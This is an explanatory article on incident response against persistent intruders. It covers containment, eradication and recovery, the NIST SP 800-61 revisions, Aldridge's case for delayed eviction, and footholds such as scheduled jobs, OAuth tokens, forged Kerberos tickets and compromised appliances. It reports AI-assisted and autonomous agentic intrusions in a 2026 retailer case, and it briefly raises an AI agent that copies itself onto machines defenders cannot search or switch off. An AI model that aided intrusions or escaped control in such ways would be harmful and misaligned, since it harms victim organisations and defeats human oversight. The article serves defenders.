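# Containment, Eradication and Recovery Against Persistent Intruders

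## Incident response and the persistent intruder

Incident response is the organised work of detecting a computer security breach, limiting it, removing the intruder and recovering from the damage. Some organisations have their own team for this, some hire a contractor, and many do both. Containment limits what an intruder can reach or do, without yet removing them. Eradication removes every foothold the intruder has within a stated boundary. A foothold is any way of getting back into a system without breaking in again. Recovery returns systems to service in a state their owner has reason to trust.

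The current edition of SP 800-61, the incident response guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It distinguishes events from incidents. An event is anything observable that happens on a computer or network, such as a login. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or that breaks or threatens to break a law or a security policy. A flood of junk traffic that takes a website offline is an incident that may end when the traffic stops, but incidents in which someone has gained access to a system are harder to close.

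### An intrusion from entry to discovery

In an invented example, a finance clerk at a surveying firm with six hundred staff receives an email on 3 March that appears to come from the firm's IT desk. The clerk follows the link and types a password into a copy of the firm's login page. An outsider can now use the clerk's account, the record that the firm's computers use to recognise a person and decide what that person may open. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, calls this stage initial access and notes that such a foothold may be short-lived. If the clerk changes the password the following week, the intruder loses access.

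The intruder uses the account to install a small program on the clerk's laptop that starts whenever the laptop does. The foothold now has persistence, meaning it survives restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. The program also opens a remote command channel, called "command and control". Through this channel, the program periodically contacts a machine the intruder runs, collects instructions and sends back results, in traffic that resembles ordinary web browsing.

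The clerk's account gives the intruder access to the finance folders, the clerk's own mail and little else. To go further, the intruder needs administrator rights, which let an account install software, read other people's files and change a machine's settings. The intruder gets these rights because a support technician once made the mistake of saving a password in a text file on a shared drive that the clerk's account can read. The intruder uses the technician's account to log in to a second machine, then a file server, then others. This is called lateral movement, and it can be hard to see because an intruder with real accounts can do much of it with tools already in the operating system.

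In this story, it leads to the directory server. Microsoft's *Overview of Active Directory Domain Services* describes a directory as a structured store of information about a network, including the names and passwords of its user accounts. The server that runs the directory also handles logons, and Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services* calls it a domain controller. Whoever controls that server can therefore create an account, or expand the powers of an existing one, anywhere in the firm. The intruder creates an account with administrator rights and a dull name that suggests a backup job. From April onwards, the intruder copies tender documents out of the firm every week or two.

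On 3 July a systems administrator notices that the technician's account logged in to the file server at three in the morning, while the technician was on holiday.

Dwell time is the time between entry and discovery. Here it is 122 days, a figure taken from real cases. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports it as the median for espionage among the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The median for all of Mandiant's cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. These figures cover only intruders who were eventually found, so they probably understate how long intruders go undetected. The surveyors at least discovered the intrusion themselves, as the victims did in 52 per cent of Mandiant's investigations.

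On 3 July, the firm knows of one account and one server that the intruder has touched. Finding out which other machines, accounts and keys are affected is called scoping. If the firm keeps its logs for 90 days, which Kutscher describes as a standard policy, its records begin in early April, too late to show the email or the first login. The firm could reset the technician's password and rebuild the file server by the end of the week, and the job would look finished, but the program on the laptop would still run and the false backup account would still give access to every system.

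Re-emergence happens when an intruder comes back through something the clean-up missed. Suppose instead that the firm finds the laptop and the false account too, but still lets staff log in from outside with only a password. If the intruder sends another email and another clerk answers it, this is re-entry through the same weakness. If the firm fixes that weakness as well and the intruder gets in through a newly discovered flaw in the mail server, this is a fresh intrusion. All three look the same to the finance office, but they are different failures for the responders, and only re-emergence shows that eradication never took place.

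### What makes an intruder persistent

The intruder in this story put most of their effort into keeping access, which many attackers would not have done. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes un-targeted attackers who go after as many devices, services or users as they can, whoever the victims are, because some machines will always be vulnerable. If one target is well defended, an attacker of this kind moves on to another. A targeted attacker is interested in a specific organisation, or works for a client who is, and may spend months preparing.

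Security practitioners call a skilled, well-funded persistent intruder an advanced persistent threat, or APT. According to NIST's glossary entry for *advanced persistent threat*, such an adversary establishes and extends footholds in an organisation's systems to take information out, to hamper the organisation's work, or to be in a position to do either later. The last purpose matters for a clean-up because an intruder who is only holding a position may do nothing visible for a long time. According to the same entry, the adversary "pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period", adapts to the defenders' resistance and is determined to keep the access it needs.

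"Persistent" is the more important of the two adjectives. Skill helps an intruder get in and hide, but intruders come back after a removal because they have an objective, and an unskilled person can have one too. The NCSC makes the related point that attackers with the patience for a long, many-staged operation frequently use tools that anyone can download. The surveyors lost their directory server through a fake web page and a careless text file. A persistent intruder aims to keep access over time and tries to regain it after losing it.

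The NCSC divides an attack into four stages: survey the target, deliver something to it, breach it, and carry out the attacker's goal (the "affect" stage). A persistent adversary repeats stages, probing again from each new position. In the last stage, the attacker may explore, widen access and establish a lasting presence, which the NCSC warns makes them harder to find and remove. Some attackers remove their traces and leave when they have what they want, while others leave a route open to use later or sell.

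Kutscher sees criminal and espionage groups diverging. In 2025, criminal groups sought immediate impact and tried to destroy their victims' ability to recover, while espionage groups sought what Kutscher calls "extreme persistence". Espionage groups using one family of hidden programs reached dwell times of nearly 400 days.

The sale of access blurs this division. Many criminal intrusions now begin with a specialist group that gains a foothold by some cheap, indiscriminate method and passes it to a second group. The median time between entry and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. An earlier compromise was the way in for 30 per cent of the ransomware operations that Mandiant investigated, twice the share of 2024. A responder who dismisses an opportunist's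 program on a laptop may therefore already be dealing with a second group that has a plan for the firm.

### The handling guide of 2012

For more than twelve years, NIST's advice on such cases was Revision 2 of SP 800-61, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012). The guide divided incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, in which the team writes up the case and applies the lessons to the next round of preparation.

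Grouping containment, eradication and recovery into one phase reflects how responders work. Cichonski and colleagues note that some incidents need no separate eradication, or that it happens during recovery. For example, an administrator who wipes a laptop and reinstalls everything removes the hidden program and restores the machine in one act. Cichonski and colleagues still put containment first because it gives responders time to design a remedy, and they give criteria for choosing a containment strategy, including the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence and how long the measure has to last. During eradication, responders delete malicious programs, disable the accounts the intruder used and close the weaknesses that let the intruder in. During recovery, they restore systems from clean backups or rebuild them, change passwords and tighten the network's defences.

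During incident response, activity "often cycles back to detection and analysis", as Cichonski and colleagues put it. Under their checklist, responders who discover more affected machines during eradication repeat the analysis to identify all the others, then contain and eradicate the incident on those as well. At the surveyors' office, the file server's logs would show connections from the clerk's laptop, so responders would examine the laptop next and, with luck, trace the intrusion to the email.

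This loop ends when responders stop finding affected machines, although the checklist does not say so explicitly. They may stop finding them because none are left, or because they lack the skill or the logs to find the rest. A careless team therefore leaves the loop sooner than a careful one, while feeling just as sure that it has finished.

Cichonski and colleagues write that a resource that has been successfully attacked "is often attacked again", or that the attacker uses similar means on other resources in the same organisation. They recommend heavier logging and monitoring during recovery, and suggest that a team judging its own performance ask whether an incident was a recurrence of an earlier one. They do not explain how a team declaring an incident over can tell whether the intruder has left or is only inactive.

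### What the 2025 revision changed

NIST (2025) announced the final text of Revision 3, which supersedes the 2012 guide, on 3 April 2025. Nelson and colleagues attribute the rewrite partly to a change in incidents. They write that at the time of Revision 2, incidents were relatively rare, most had a narrow and well-defined scope, and response and recovery usually took a day or two, whereas now incidents are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. The trend is hard to dispute, but the contrast is slightly overstated, since Cichonski and colleagues had already warned that recovery from a large incident might take months.

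Nelson and colleagues' other reason is that they no longer think one static document can hold the details of how to respond, which change so often and differ so much between technologies and organisations. They therefore removed the handling guide, including its equipment lists, advice on evidence and checklist of steps. Readers who want procedures can go to a NIST website or CISA's playbooks. Revision 2 did not give complete procedures either. Cichonski and colleagues called step-by-step instructions for every incident infeasible, and left out detailed advice on eradication because it depends on the operating system and the application.

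Nelson and colleagues replace the guide with a long table of recommendations, considerations and notes, arranged by the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general scheme for managing security risk. Govern covers strategy and policy, Identify covers understanding risks, and Protect covers safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover cover what happens once something has gone wrong, and these three now make up incident response proper. They match the old phases to the functions as follows.

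| Phase in Revision 2 (2012) | Functions in Revision 3 (2025) |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (improvement) |

"Improvement" is a category within Identify. It appears in every row because Nelson and colleagues want teams to share lessons as they learn them rather than when the case ends. The old third phase is now split between two functions. Containment and eradication belong to Respond, while recovery is its own function and may start before the response ends.

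Containment "refers to preventing the expansion of an incident". Eradication is first defined as "mitigating an incident's effects", which a firm could do with the intruder still inside. Under the stricter wording of the next sentence, eradication may be necessary to "eliminate persistence mechanisms and entry points". In 2012 the things to eliminate were "components of the incident". The new wording suits a persistent intruder much better, because the surveyors' false backup account may have played no part in the theft so far and is there only as a way back in.

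In recovery, staff put systems back into ordinary use, check that they are "functioning normally" and, where necessary, repair the weaknesses that allowed the incident. Normal functioning is weak evidence that a careful intruder is gone, because the intruder's program has been on the clerk's laptop since March without disrupting the clerk's work. Elsewhere in the table, Nelson and colleagues say that staff should also check the backups and the restored systems for signs of compromise before using them.

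### Boundary and completeness

Their first recommendation on eradication is to "identify all affected hosts and services within the organization". This assumes that the organization has a clear boundary and that the list can be complete, and containment and recovery depend on the same assumptions. Containment requires a boundary that the intruder has not already crossed, eradication requires a full list of footholds inside that boundary, and recovery requires a copy of each system from before the intruder touched it. The surveyors' logs begin in April, so they cannot tell which of their backups are old enough.

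A persistent intruder works against both assumptions. Nelson and colleagues say that estimating the size of an incident is one of the hardest parts of the work, and warn that after a superficial search the incident may continue indefinitely on machines that nobody is watching. If a highly sophisticated intruder's methods are not fully known, they say, it may be necessary to replace the hardware of all the compromised systems. This is sensible when responders don't know what is inside a machine, but they still need to know which machines are compromised.

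The boundary is just as unclear. Kutscher describes attackers who break into a software supplier, steal its keys and use them to enter its customers' systems. A customer can search every computer it owns and find nothing, because the foothold is at the supplier. The intruder's own machines are always outside the boundary, as is whatever the intruder learned about the firm during those 122 days.

Revision 3 lists as one outcome that an organisation declares the end of recovery "based on criteria", which Nelson and colleagues leave the organisation to choose. It is an open question what criteria would justify that declaration against an adversary who adapts and intends to return. It is also an open question whether any criteria could justify it if the adversary were an AI agent able to install working copies of itself on machines that the defender can neither search nor switch off.

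## Containment and the question of when to act

On 3 July the surveyors' administrator could unplug the file server from the network. That would be containment, but the server would still be compromised, because whatever the intruder had installed would stay on its disk and start working again when someone reconnected it. The intruder would also keep every foothold outside the file server.

If an intruder could carry on after responders lifted every temporary barrier at once, reconnecting cables and unblocking accounts, the intrusion has been contained but not eradicated. Containment also disrupts normal work for as long as it lasts. For example, users cannot reach files on a server that is disconnected from the network.

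### The main measures

The bluntest containment measure is to disconnect machines from the network. CISA recommends this as the immediate response to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. If several parts of a network seem affected, CISA's checklist for victims, *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, advises responders to disconnect them at the switch, the device that joins the cables, because they may not have time to disconnect each computer individually. They should turn a machine off only if they cannot disconnect it, since powering down erases the evidence in its working memory. Nelson and colleagues suggest setting up security tools to move a compromised machine automatically to an isolated network for repair.

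Disabling accounts works against an intruder who logs in with stolen passwords, but the intruder will notice at the next login attempt. CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), written with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes an option the intruder is less likely to notice, reducing what the account may do. The surveyors could remove the technician's right to log in to the directory server and leave the account's other rights unchanged.

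Responders can also block the command channel by setting the firewall to refuse traffic to the addresses that the hidden program contacts. The program stays in place but receives no instructions. But CISA and its partners point out that an intruder can cheaply set up new addresses, and the defenders then lose sight of traffic they could previously watch.

Segmenting the network means dividing it so that machines in one part cannot reach machines in another. Staff computers rarely need to connect to each other directly, so a firm can often block those connections with little disruption. An intruder on the clerk's laptop would then have to find another way to the file server.

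Finally, responders can watch the intruder in a restricted environment. Some organisations redirect an attacker to a sandbox, a sealed environment where the attacker can do no harm, and collect evidence there. Cichonski and colleagues count this as a form of containment, but they want the legal department consulted first and they rule out watching by any other means. An organisation that knowingly leaves a machine compromised, they reason, may be liable if the attacker uses it against somebody else. In the matching entry of the 2025 revision, Nelson and colleagues keep the legal advice but leave out the ban. Elsewhere they take a softer position, asking responders to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker.

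### Choosing a measure

Cichonski and colleagues give six criteria for choosing a containment strategy:

- the potential damage and theft
- the need to preserve evidence
- the availability of services
- the time and resources the strategy takes
- its effectiveness, meaning whether it contains the incident fully or partly
- its duration, from a workaround that comes out after four hours to a permanent change

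For the surveyors, unplugging the file server is quick and stops the theft from that machine. But it disrupts service, which matters if a tender is due on Friday, and it is only partly effective because the intruder has other ways in. The criteria conflict like this in most real cases, and Cichonski and colleagues don't say how to weight them. They also leave out what the intruder will do after noticing the response, which is the most important question when the intruder is persistent.

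Some malicious programs can react automatically to containment by causing more damage. For example, a program on a compromised machine might regularly send a test signal, or "ping", to another machine. If a responder disconnects the compromised machine, the pings fail, and the program overwrites or encrypts the whole hard drive.

In May 2026, according to the network and security company Akamai, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) infected code packages that software developers share. It stole access tokens, the digital keys that let a developer's tools log in without a password. Revoking a stolen token quickly is normally good practice, but if somebody did so here, the worm wiped the victim's home directory. According to *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, the software company Infinum's account of its own response, the worm checked the token every 60 seconds for 24 hours.

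For an August 2026 campaign with the same kind of switch, SANS, a security training organisation, recommends isolating the machine first, cleaning it, and only then revoking the token. That order would be wrong in Cichonski and colleagues' example, where isolation itself triggers the damage. Responders therefore need to know something about the program before choosing an order, which modestly supports investigating first.

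### Aldridge's case for waiting

Jim Aldridge of Mandiant made a much stronger argument for investigating first at the Black Hat security conference in 2012. *Remediating Targeted-threat Intrusions* (Aldridge, 2012) describes the traditional method as finding an infected machine, containing it immediately and moving on to the next. Aldridge thinks this was appropriate against automated threats, but he calls it "whack-a-mole" against a persistent human adversary, because the responders keep removing machines without removing the intruder.

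He recommends preparing quietly, typically for four to eight weeks, while investigators work out the scope. During this time administrators should not reset the passwords of compromised accounts, block the intruder's addresses or rebuild machines. They should improve their logs until they can, for example, list within 24 hours every machine a given account has logged in to. They should also plan a change of every password in the organisation, which is usually the hardest part of the job.

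The removal then takes 24 to 48 hours, typically over a weekend. Staff disconnect the organisation from the internet, block the intruder's known addresses, reset the passwords, rebuild or replace the compromised machines and add new defences. They check that each step has worked before they reconnect. Responders now call this operation an eviction. Aldridge allows that several smaller operations may be better than one in a large network.

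His argument needs four premises, and critics of delay can dispute each of them.

**The intruder watches the responders and reacts.** If the surveyors rebuild the file server, the intruder learns which programs and addresses they know about and switches to others. The responders then see nothing until somebody outside, often the police, tells them that the intruder is still there. CISA and its partners agree, and list early password resets and early blocking among the common mistakes in incident handling. However, an opportunist may not be watching, and a persistent intruder may learn of the investigation anyway, because it is hard to keep a secret for two months from someone who may be reading the firm's email. Responders usually plan on separate systems to prevent this, but if the secret still gets out in week five, the firm has put up with five weeks of theft and gained little.

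Aldridge reports that persistent attackers commonly install several unrelated hidden programs, and that some give each program its own command address so that finding one does not expose the rest. This premise is hard to fault, but an intruder can also use the waiting time to add more footholds. Cichonski and colleagues call delayed containment "dangerous" because the attacker could gain more rights or compromise other systems. Aldridge's answer rests on the assumption that the intruder has probably been inside for years and already has all the access they want. It fails if the intruder arrived recently.

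Aldridge assumes that responders will learn a lot by waiting, because he has in mind a victim that has never dealt with a targeted intrusion and can see little of what happens on its own machines. An organisation with a round-the-clock security team may already know most of what it needs, and Aldridge accepts that it can follow a shorter process. He also wants everyone to contain new activity immediately once the removal is over, because the organisation is then starting from a clean state. His advice to wait is therefore meant only for when a poorly prepared victim first discovers a well-established intruder.

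Waiting is reasonable when the damage in the meantime is bearable. At the surveyors' firm, the intruder has been copying tender documents since April, and another month of copying may add little harm. Aldridge makes an exception where criminals are stealing money almost in real time, because the continuing theft does more harm than alerting the intruder would. The slides for his talk, *Targeted Intrusion Remediation*, add the case of a company that would go out of business if a rival obtained a particular secret. That company should restrict access to the secret immediately and try to do as little else as possible.

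Thefts of money are not rare. In November 2026, India's computer emergency response team warned that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business procedures to trigger payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). A bank in that position should not spend eight weeks improving its logs before acting.

### What fast extortion changes

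The assumption that the damage is bearable is hardest to defend in extortion cases, because a ransomware group can do most of its harm in one night, whereas a spy's theft adds up gradually. Aldridge's preparation would last two to four times as long as the 14-day median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 cases, but only a quarter to a half as long as the median for espionage.

Because the median time for one criminal group to pass access to another is 22 seconds, Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as signs of a second intrusion and removing the malware before an intruder starts working by hand inside the network. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this kind of hand-off appeared in only 9 per cent of the 2025 investigations, up from 4 per cent in 2022. But responders looking at a fresh alert can't tell whether it belongs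 to that 9 per cent, and if they guess wrong, they can lose the whole network.

Secrecy still matters when responders have to act quickly. CISA and its partners warned in 2020 that an intruder who realises the victim knows may set off ransomware. In its ransomware checklist, CISA tells victims to isolate machines immediately but in a coordinated way, using telephones or some other separate channel to arrange it, so that the intruder cannot encrypt everything before the network goes down. This keeps Aldridge's idea of acting everywhere at once but shortens the preparation from weeks to perhaps an hour.

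Australia's official guidance has moved in a similar direction. The March 2026 edition of the *Guidelines for cyber security incidents* (2026) advises that an organisation "may wish to allow" an intrusion to continue briefly to understand it, and should as far as possible do all the removal work in one planned outage so that the intruder gets no warning. The *Information security manual (December 2026)* (2026) permits organisations to let an intrusion continue only "in limited circumstances". It also drops the advice to use a single outage, and instead advises organisations to coordinate and sequence the work while balancing the risk of re-compromise against the need to keep the business running. Neither edition explains the change, so it would be an overstatement to call it a rejection of Aldridge's position.

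### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows when waiting is worth it. The figures are hypothetical. Let p0 be the chance of removing the intruder completely today, and p1 the chance after T more days of scoping. F is the loss from a failed removal, and d is the damage the intruder does each day during the wait.

Acting today has an expected cost of (1 − p0) × F. Waiting has an expected cost of d × T for the damage during the wait, plus (1 − p1) × F for the chance that the removal fails anyway. Waiting is therefore cheaper only if

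(p1 − p0) × F > d × T.

Suppose that p0 is 0.2, p1 is 0.8, F is $10 million and T is 21 days. The left side is then $6 million.

| Daily damage (d) | Damage during the wait (d × T) | Total expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2.1 million | $4.1 million | $8 million |
| $1 million | $21 million | $23 million | $8 million |

Waiting pays in the first row and fails badly in the second. The two options cost the same at about $286,000 a day.

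The result depends heavily on p1, which nobody can measure because it depends on footholds that nobody has found. If three weeks of scoping raised the chance of success only to 0.4, waiting would be the worse choice even at $100,000 of damage a day, because the $2.1 million of damage would exceed the $2 million gain. People who have just hired an expensive team of investigators may well overestimate p1.

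The formula also assumes steady damage, which suits espionage better than extortion. Extortion adds a term, q × L, to the right side, where q is the chance that the intruder encrypts the network during the wait and L is the resulting loss. With daily damage of $100,000 and a loss of $30 million, a 13 per cent chance of encryption within the three weeks is enough to cancel the benefit of waiting.

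Partial containment can reduce the cost of waiting if the restrictions hold and do not alarm the intruder. Suppose quiet restrictions cut the daily damage from $1 million to $200,000. Three weeks of waiting then cost $4.2 million, and waiting is worthwhile as long as p1 stays above 0.62. If the intruder gets around the restrictions after one day and nobody notices, the wait costs $20.2 million.

### The attack on a US retailer

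A case from September 2026 shows how quickly a partial barrier can fail. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (12 November 2026) describes attackers who had gained control of a retailer's public web server and could send it commands through a web shell, a hidden page that intruders plant for this purpose.

On 22 September the intruders were typing commands by hand and making no progress. Across 110 actions they made three typing errors, and their commands averaged about 45 characters. Security software stopped every malicious program they tried to run, including one they tried five times in about 20 minutes without changing anything.

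On 23 September the attackers submitted about 50 scripts in roughly two hours. The median script had more than 500 characters, and none contained a typing error. The scripts labelled their results neatly, and several opened with comments that set out a hypothesis, referred to earlier results and corrected a previous conclusion. Symantec has high confidence that an AI model wrote them. The attackers began to query the retailer's SolarWinds Orion software, which monitors servers, and about ten minutes later they were using one of its bundled components to run commands on a second server. They then stole credentials for the retailer's wider network, although Symantec saw no data theft or encryption.

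AI seems to have let attackers who had kept repeating a failed step work out unfamiliar software in minutes. None of the techniques was new, and a skilled human might have found the same route. Symantec cannot know how the same people would have done without AI. It has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May 2026, most of them in September.

A person was probably still doing part of the work. Commands were always at least seven seconds apart, and pauses of two to eight minutes came before changes of strategy, which fits somebody copying results into an AI tool and pasting the answers back. Symantec has moderate confidence in this explanation. Other attackers have already removed this manual step. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which autonomous AI agents carried out intrusions across several platforms with standard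 tools.

This weakens the case for partial containment. The security software stopped particular programs, but the attackers could still run commands on the server and use it to look for another way. Such a restriction delays intruders only until they get around it, and a plan that counts on having three weeks is risky if they can consult an AI model. Partial measures can still be useful if they take away the ability to run commands, or if somebody is watching and ready to disconnect the machine as soon as the intruder changes method. Five blocked attempts in 20 minutes were a good reason to take the web server off the network on 22 September.

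Even that would not have removed the attackers. Scripts in the same labelled style had run on three database servers in the same network on 18 September, four days before the blocked attempts. If the retailer had isolated the web server and declared the matter closed, it would have made the mistake Aldridge described.

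## Where an intruder's access survives a clean-up

A foothold can be a program, a password, an entry in a settings file or a whole device, so responders who look for only one kind will miss the others. CISA (2026) describes a hidden program on Cisco firewalls that let intruders return to the devices "without re-exploiting vulnerabilities", which suggests a test for footholds of every kind. An intruder has a foothold if they could still get in after the surveyors had fixed every flaw in their software, even if no employee ever fell for a false email again. By this test, the program on the clerk's laptop, the technician's stolen password and the false backup account are all footholds.

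Where a foothold is kept largely determines why a clean-up misses it and what will remove it.

### Programs and scheduled jobs

The usual way to clean a computer is to run security software, delete whatever it finds and restart. This works if there is only one copy of the malicious program and nothing restores it. But every common operating system has a scheduler, which runs jobs such as backups at set times, and an intruder can add a job to it. Microsoft describes a web hosting account in which a scheduled job rebuilt a malicious file at regular intervals, so the file would return if an administrator deleted it. The job also restricted the file's permissions to make it harder to delete.

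*The global socket*, a Microsoft report of 11 November (Gund and Maniath, 2026), describes a similar problem on Linux servers. Attackers break in through a flaw in a web application and install GSocket, a free remote-access tool. They stay connected after the owner patches the application, because GSocket runs independently of it.

IntelFusions' *Hackers keep Linux server access after the bug is patched* (2026), which summarises the Microsoft findings, reports that the number of devices with GSocket-related detections rose by 356.2 per cent between March and August 2026. Web applications and hosting accounted for 87.1 per cent of the incidents that Microsoft could attribute. Education and research was the most affected sector, probably because universities run many websites that are hard to keep track of, rather than because attackers singled them out.

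Detections rose steeply, but it is hard to say how much of the rise comes from new intrusions. The rise was uneven from month to month, the data cover only machines that run Microsoft's security product, and detections can also increase because the product gets better at finding a tool. GSocket also has legitimate uses, so some of the detections may be harmless.

Blocking the command channel does not work well here either. The server and the attacker each connect outwards to a public relay service, which joins them over an encrypted channel, so the server never connects directly to an attacker's machine that a firewall could block. Both ends connect using a shared secret, and anyone who has it can reconnect later. In the intrusions Microsoft analysed, the attackers also disguised the program, kept spare copies and added several instructions to restart it.

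IntelFusions reports that Microsoft advises removing the tool, its start-up entries and its leftover files, then verifying that connections to the relay have stopped. Checking the connections can expose a copy that the file search missed, but not a second foothold that uses another channel. If the intruder had administrator rights, wiping the disk and reinstalling from a known-good copy is safer, since deleting files removes only the pieces that responders have found.

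### Passwords, sessions and cloud permissions

Wiping the clerk's laptop would not stop the intruder from using the technician's password. Responders cannot delete the intruder's copy, so they have to make the firm's systems stop accepting that password. They should also set the new password from a clean machine. If the technician types it on a computer that the intruder still controls, the intruder can capture it too.

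When a person logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that shows the person has logged in, so they do not have to type a password on every page. An intruder who steals the token can use it from another computer and be treated as the logged-in user, without a password or a code from a phone. Not all services end existing sessions when the password changes, so responders revoke the sessions as a separate step. They also check which phones and security keys the account accepts, because an intruder may have registered one.

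In cloud services, an application can have its own access to a person's account. For example, a surveyor might allow a calendar tool to read their mail. Under the OAuth standard, the mail service gives the tool its own token, which can keep working after the surveyor changes the password and gets a new laptop. If the tool is malicious, or somebody steals its token, an intruder can read the surveyor's mail. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* describes the threat of attackers using compromised OAuth tokens to bypass multi-factor login and insert malicious code through the automated systems that build software.

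An intruder's access through an approved cloud application is recorded at the cloud provider, so a search of the firm's computers will not find it. An administrator has to review the approved applications, withdraw any permissions that nobody can account for and cancel their tokens. Intruders can also add their own secret key to a legitimate application, so the administrator has to check the keys of the remaining applications.

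### Forged credentials

An intruder who controls a domain controller can do worse than steal passwords, because the server holds the secret that the whole network uses to authenticate its users.

Active Directory handles logins with a protocol called Kerberos. When a user logs in, the domain controller issues a ticket, an encrypted statement of the user's identity and group memberships. The user's computer later presents this ticket to get access to services such as file servers and mail. The domain controller encrypts the ticket with a key derived from the password of krbtgt, an account that no person logs in with. It keeps no list of the tickets it has issued and checks a ticket by decrypting it with the same key, so anyone who has copied that key can make a ticket that names any user and grants any rights. If the surveyors reset the passwords of all six hundred staff but left krbtgt's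 unchanged, the intruder could still forge an administrator's ticket.

Resetting the krbtgt password once is not enough to shut out an intruder who has stolen its key. Domain controllers keep the current password and the previous one, so that tickets issued shortly before a change still work. The stolen key therefore still works after the first reset and stops working after the second.

| | Current key | Previous key | Does a ticket forged with K0 work? |
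|---|---|---|---|
| Before the resets | K0 | an older key | Yes |
| After the first reset | K1 | K0 | Yes |
| After the second reset | K2 | K1 | No |

Microsoft advises administrators to wait at least ten hours, the default lifetime of a ticket, between the two resets. By then the legitimate tickets made with K0 have expired and the first change has had time to reach every domain controller. A quicker second reset shuts the intruder out sooner but can break logins across the firm. The resets don't help if the intruder is still on a domain controller and can copy the new key.

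Sign-on systems have the same weakness. Many firms let staff use one login for outside cloud services. After the login, the firm's sign-on server produces a short statement about the user and signs it with a private key. The cloud service checks the signature against a certificate it already holds and lets the user in. An intruder who has stolen the private key can sign a statement about any user, including a claim that the user passed the second login step. Changing passwords doesn't stop this, because the cloud service never receives a password.

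The firm has to create a new signing key, give the matching certificate to every cloud service and make sure that every service stops trusting the old certificate. That last step is easy to miss, because systems often trust both certificates during a changeover so that staff can keep working.

### Appliances and the Barracuda case

A network appliance is a device built for one job, such as filtering email or connecting remote staff. Owners usually cannot install security software on it, and they see only the logs the manufacturer provides. In a series of espionage cases involving such devices, Mandiant often could not establish how the intruders got in, because they had been inside for longer than the victims kept logs.

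Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is an appliance that scans incoming mail. Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability*, describe how a group they link to the Chinese state broke into gateways from October 2022 by sending emails with attachments that exploited a flaw in the part of the gateway that screens attachments. Barracuda discovered the activity on 19 May 2023. Barracuda (2023) says it patched every gateway worldwide the next day and sent out a second patch on 21 May.

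These patches were meant to remove the intruders as well as close the flaw. The intruders responded almost immediately, modifying seven components of one hidden program and at least two of another between 22 and 24 May. Over the same days they targeted victims in at least 16 countries. On 6 June Barracuda told customers to replace compromised gateways "regardless of patch version level", as Krebs on Security (2023) reported, and offered the new ones free. The intruders seem to have expected this too. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, reports that Mandiant saw them rapidly install another hidden program on selected gateways after Barracuda told customers to replace them.

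ITPro's *FBI alerts Barracuda customers after ineffective patch* explains that Barracuda chose to replace gateways after finding that it could not guarantee the removal of the malicious programs. The headline's "ineffective" is too broad. Mandiant, quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *Barracuda hackers anticipated ESG patch and deployed new backdoors*, had seen no new successful break-ins through the flaw since the patch, and put the share of compromised gateways at 5 per cent. On that evidence, the patch protected the other 95 per cent. It failed on the gateways where the intruders already had programs running and could change them faster than Barracuda could write a remedy.

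Replacing a gateway was expensive but sensible, because Barracuda no longer had to identify every program the intruders had installed. But it did not remove everything the intruders had gained. Larsen and colleagues saw them copy customers' security certificates from the gateways and, in some cases, move on into the victim's network. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) has a separate note for customers who had managed their gateway with privileged company accounts. If the intruders had captured those credentials, they could keep using them after the gateway was replaced. Barracuda had examined only its own product, and told customers to review the rest of their networks.

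### Firmware and Emergency Directive 25-03

Firmware is software stored in a device's chips, and some of it runs before the operating system starts. Reinstalling the operating system usually leaves firmware unchanged, and ordinary security software inspects little of it. Responders can overwrite it with a copy signed by the manufacturer. If they cannot trust the result, they replace the hardware.

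On 25 September 2025, CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive, ordered US civilian agencies to deal with an advanced intruder who had exploited previously unknown flaws in Cisco firewalls. The intruder had altered the start-up code of some devices so that the access survived restarts and upgrades. Agencies had until the end of the next day to send CISA copies of the memory of their public-facing ASA firewalls, the product line under attack. If CISA's procedure detected a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the firewall immediately but leave it switched on to preserve the evidence. Agencies also had to install the latest updates on clean devices and permanently disconnect any models for which Cisco's support ended by 30 September.

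Cisco (2025) saw the altered start-up code only on older models without Secure Boot, which checks that start-up code is genuine before the device runs it. For those models, it issued an upgrade that looks for the alteration and removes it automatically. Cisco said it had no evidence of successful compromise on the other platforms, and stated with high confidence that upgrading would break the intruder's chain of attack.

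That confidence was misplaced for firewalls the intruder had already entered. On 23 April 2026 CISA and Britain's NCSC published an analysis of Firestarter, a hidden program that can survive updates on newer Cisco models. According to CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls*, CISA found it after noticing suspicious connections from a federal agency's firewall. The intruders had installed Firestarter before the agency applied the September patches, and it remained afterwards. In March 2026 they used it to reinstall another program, which had earlier given them access to the firewall's settings, credentials and encryption keys.

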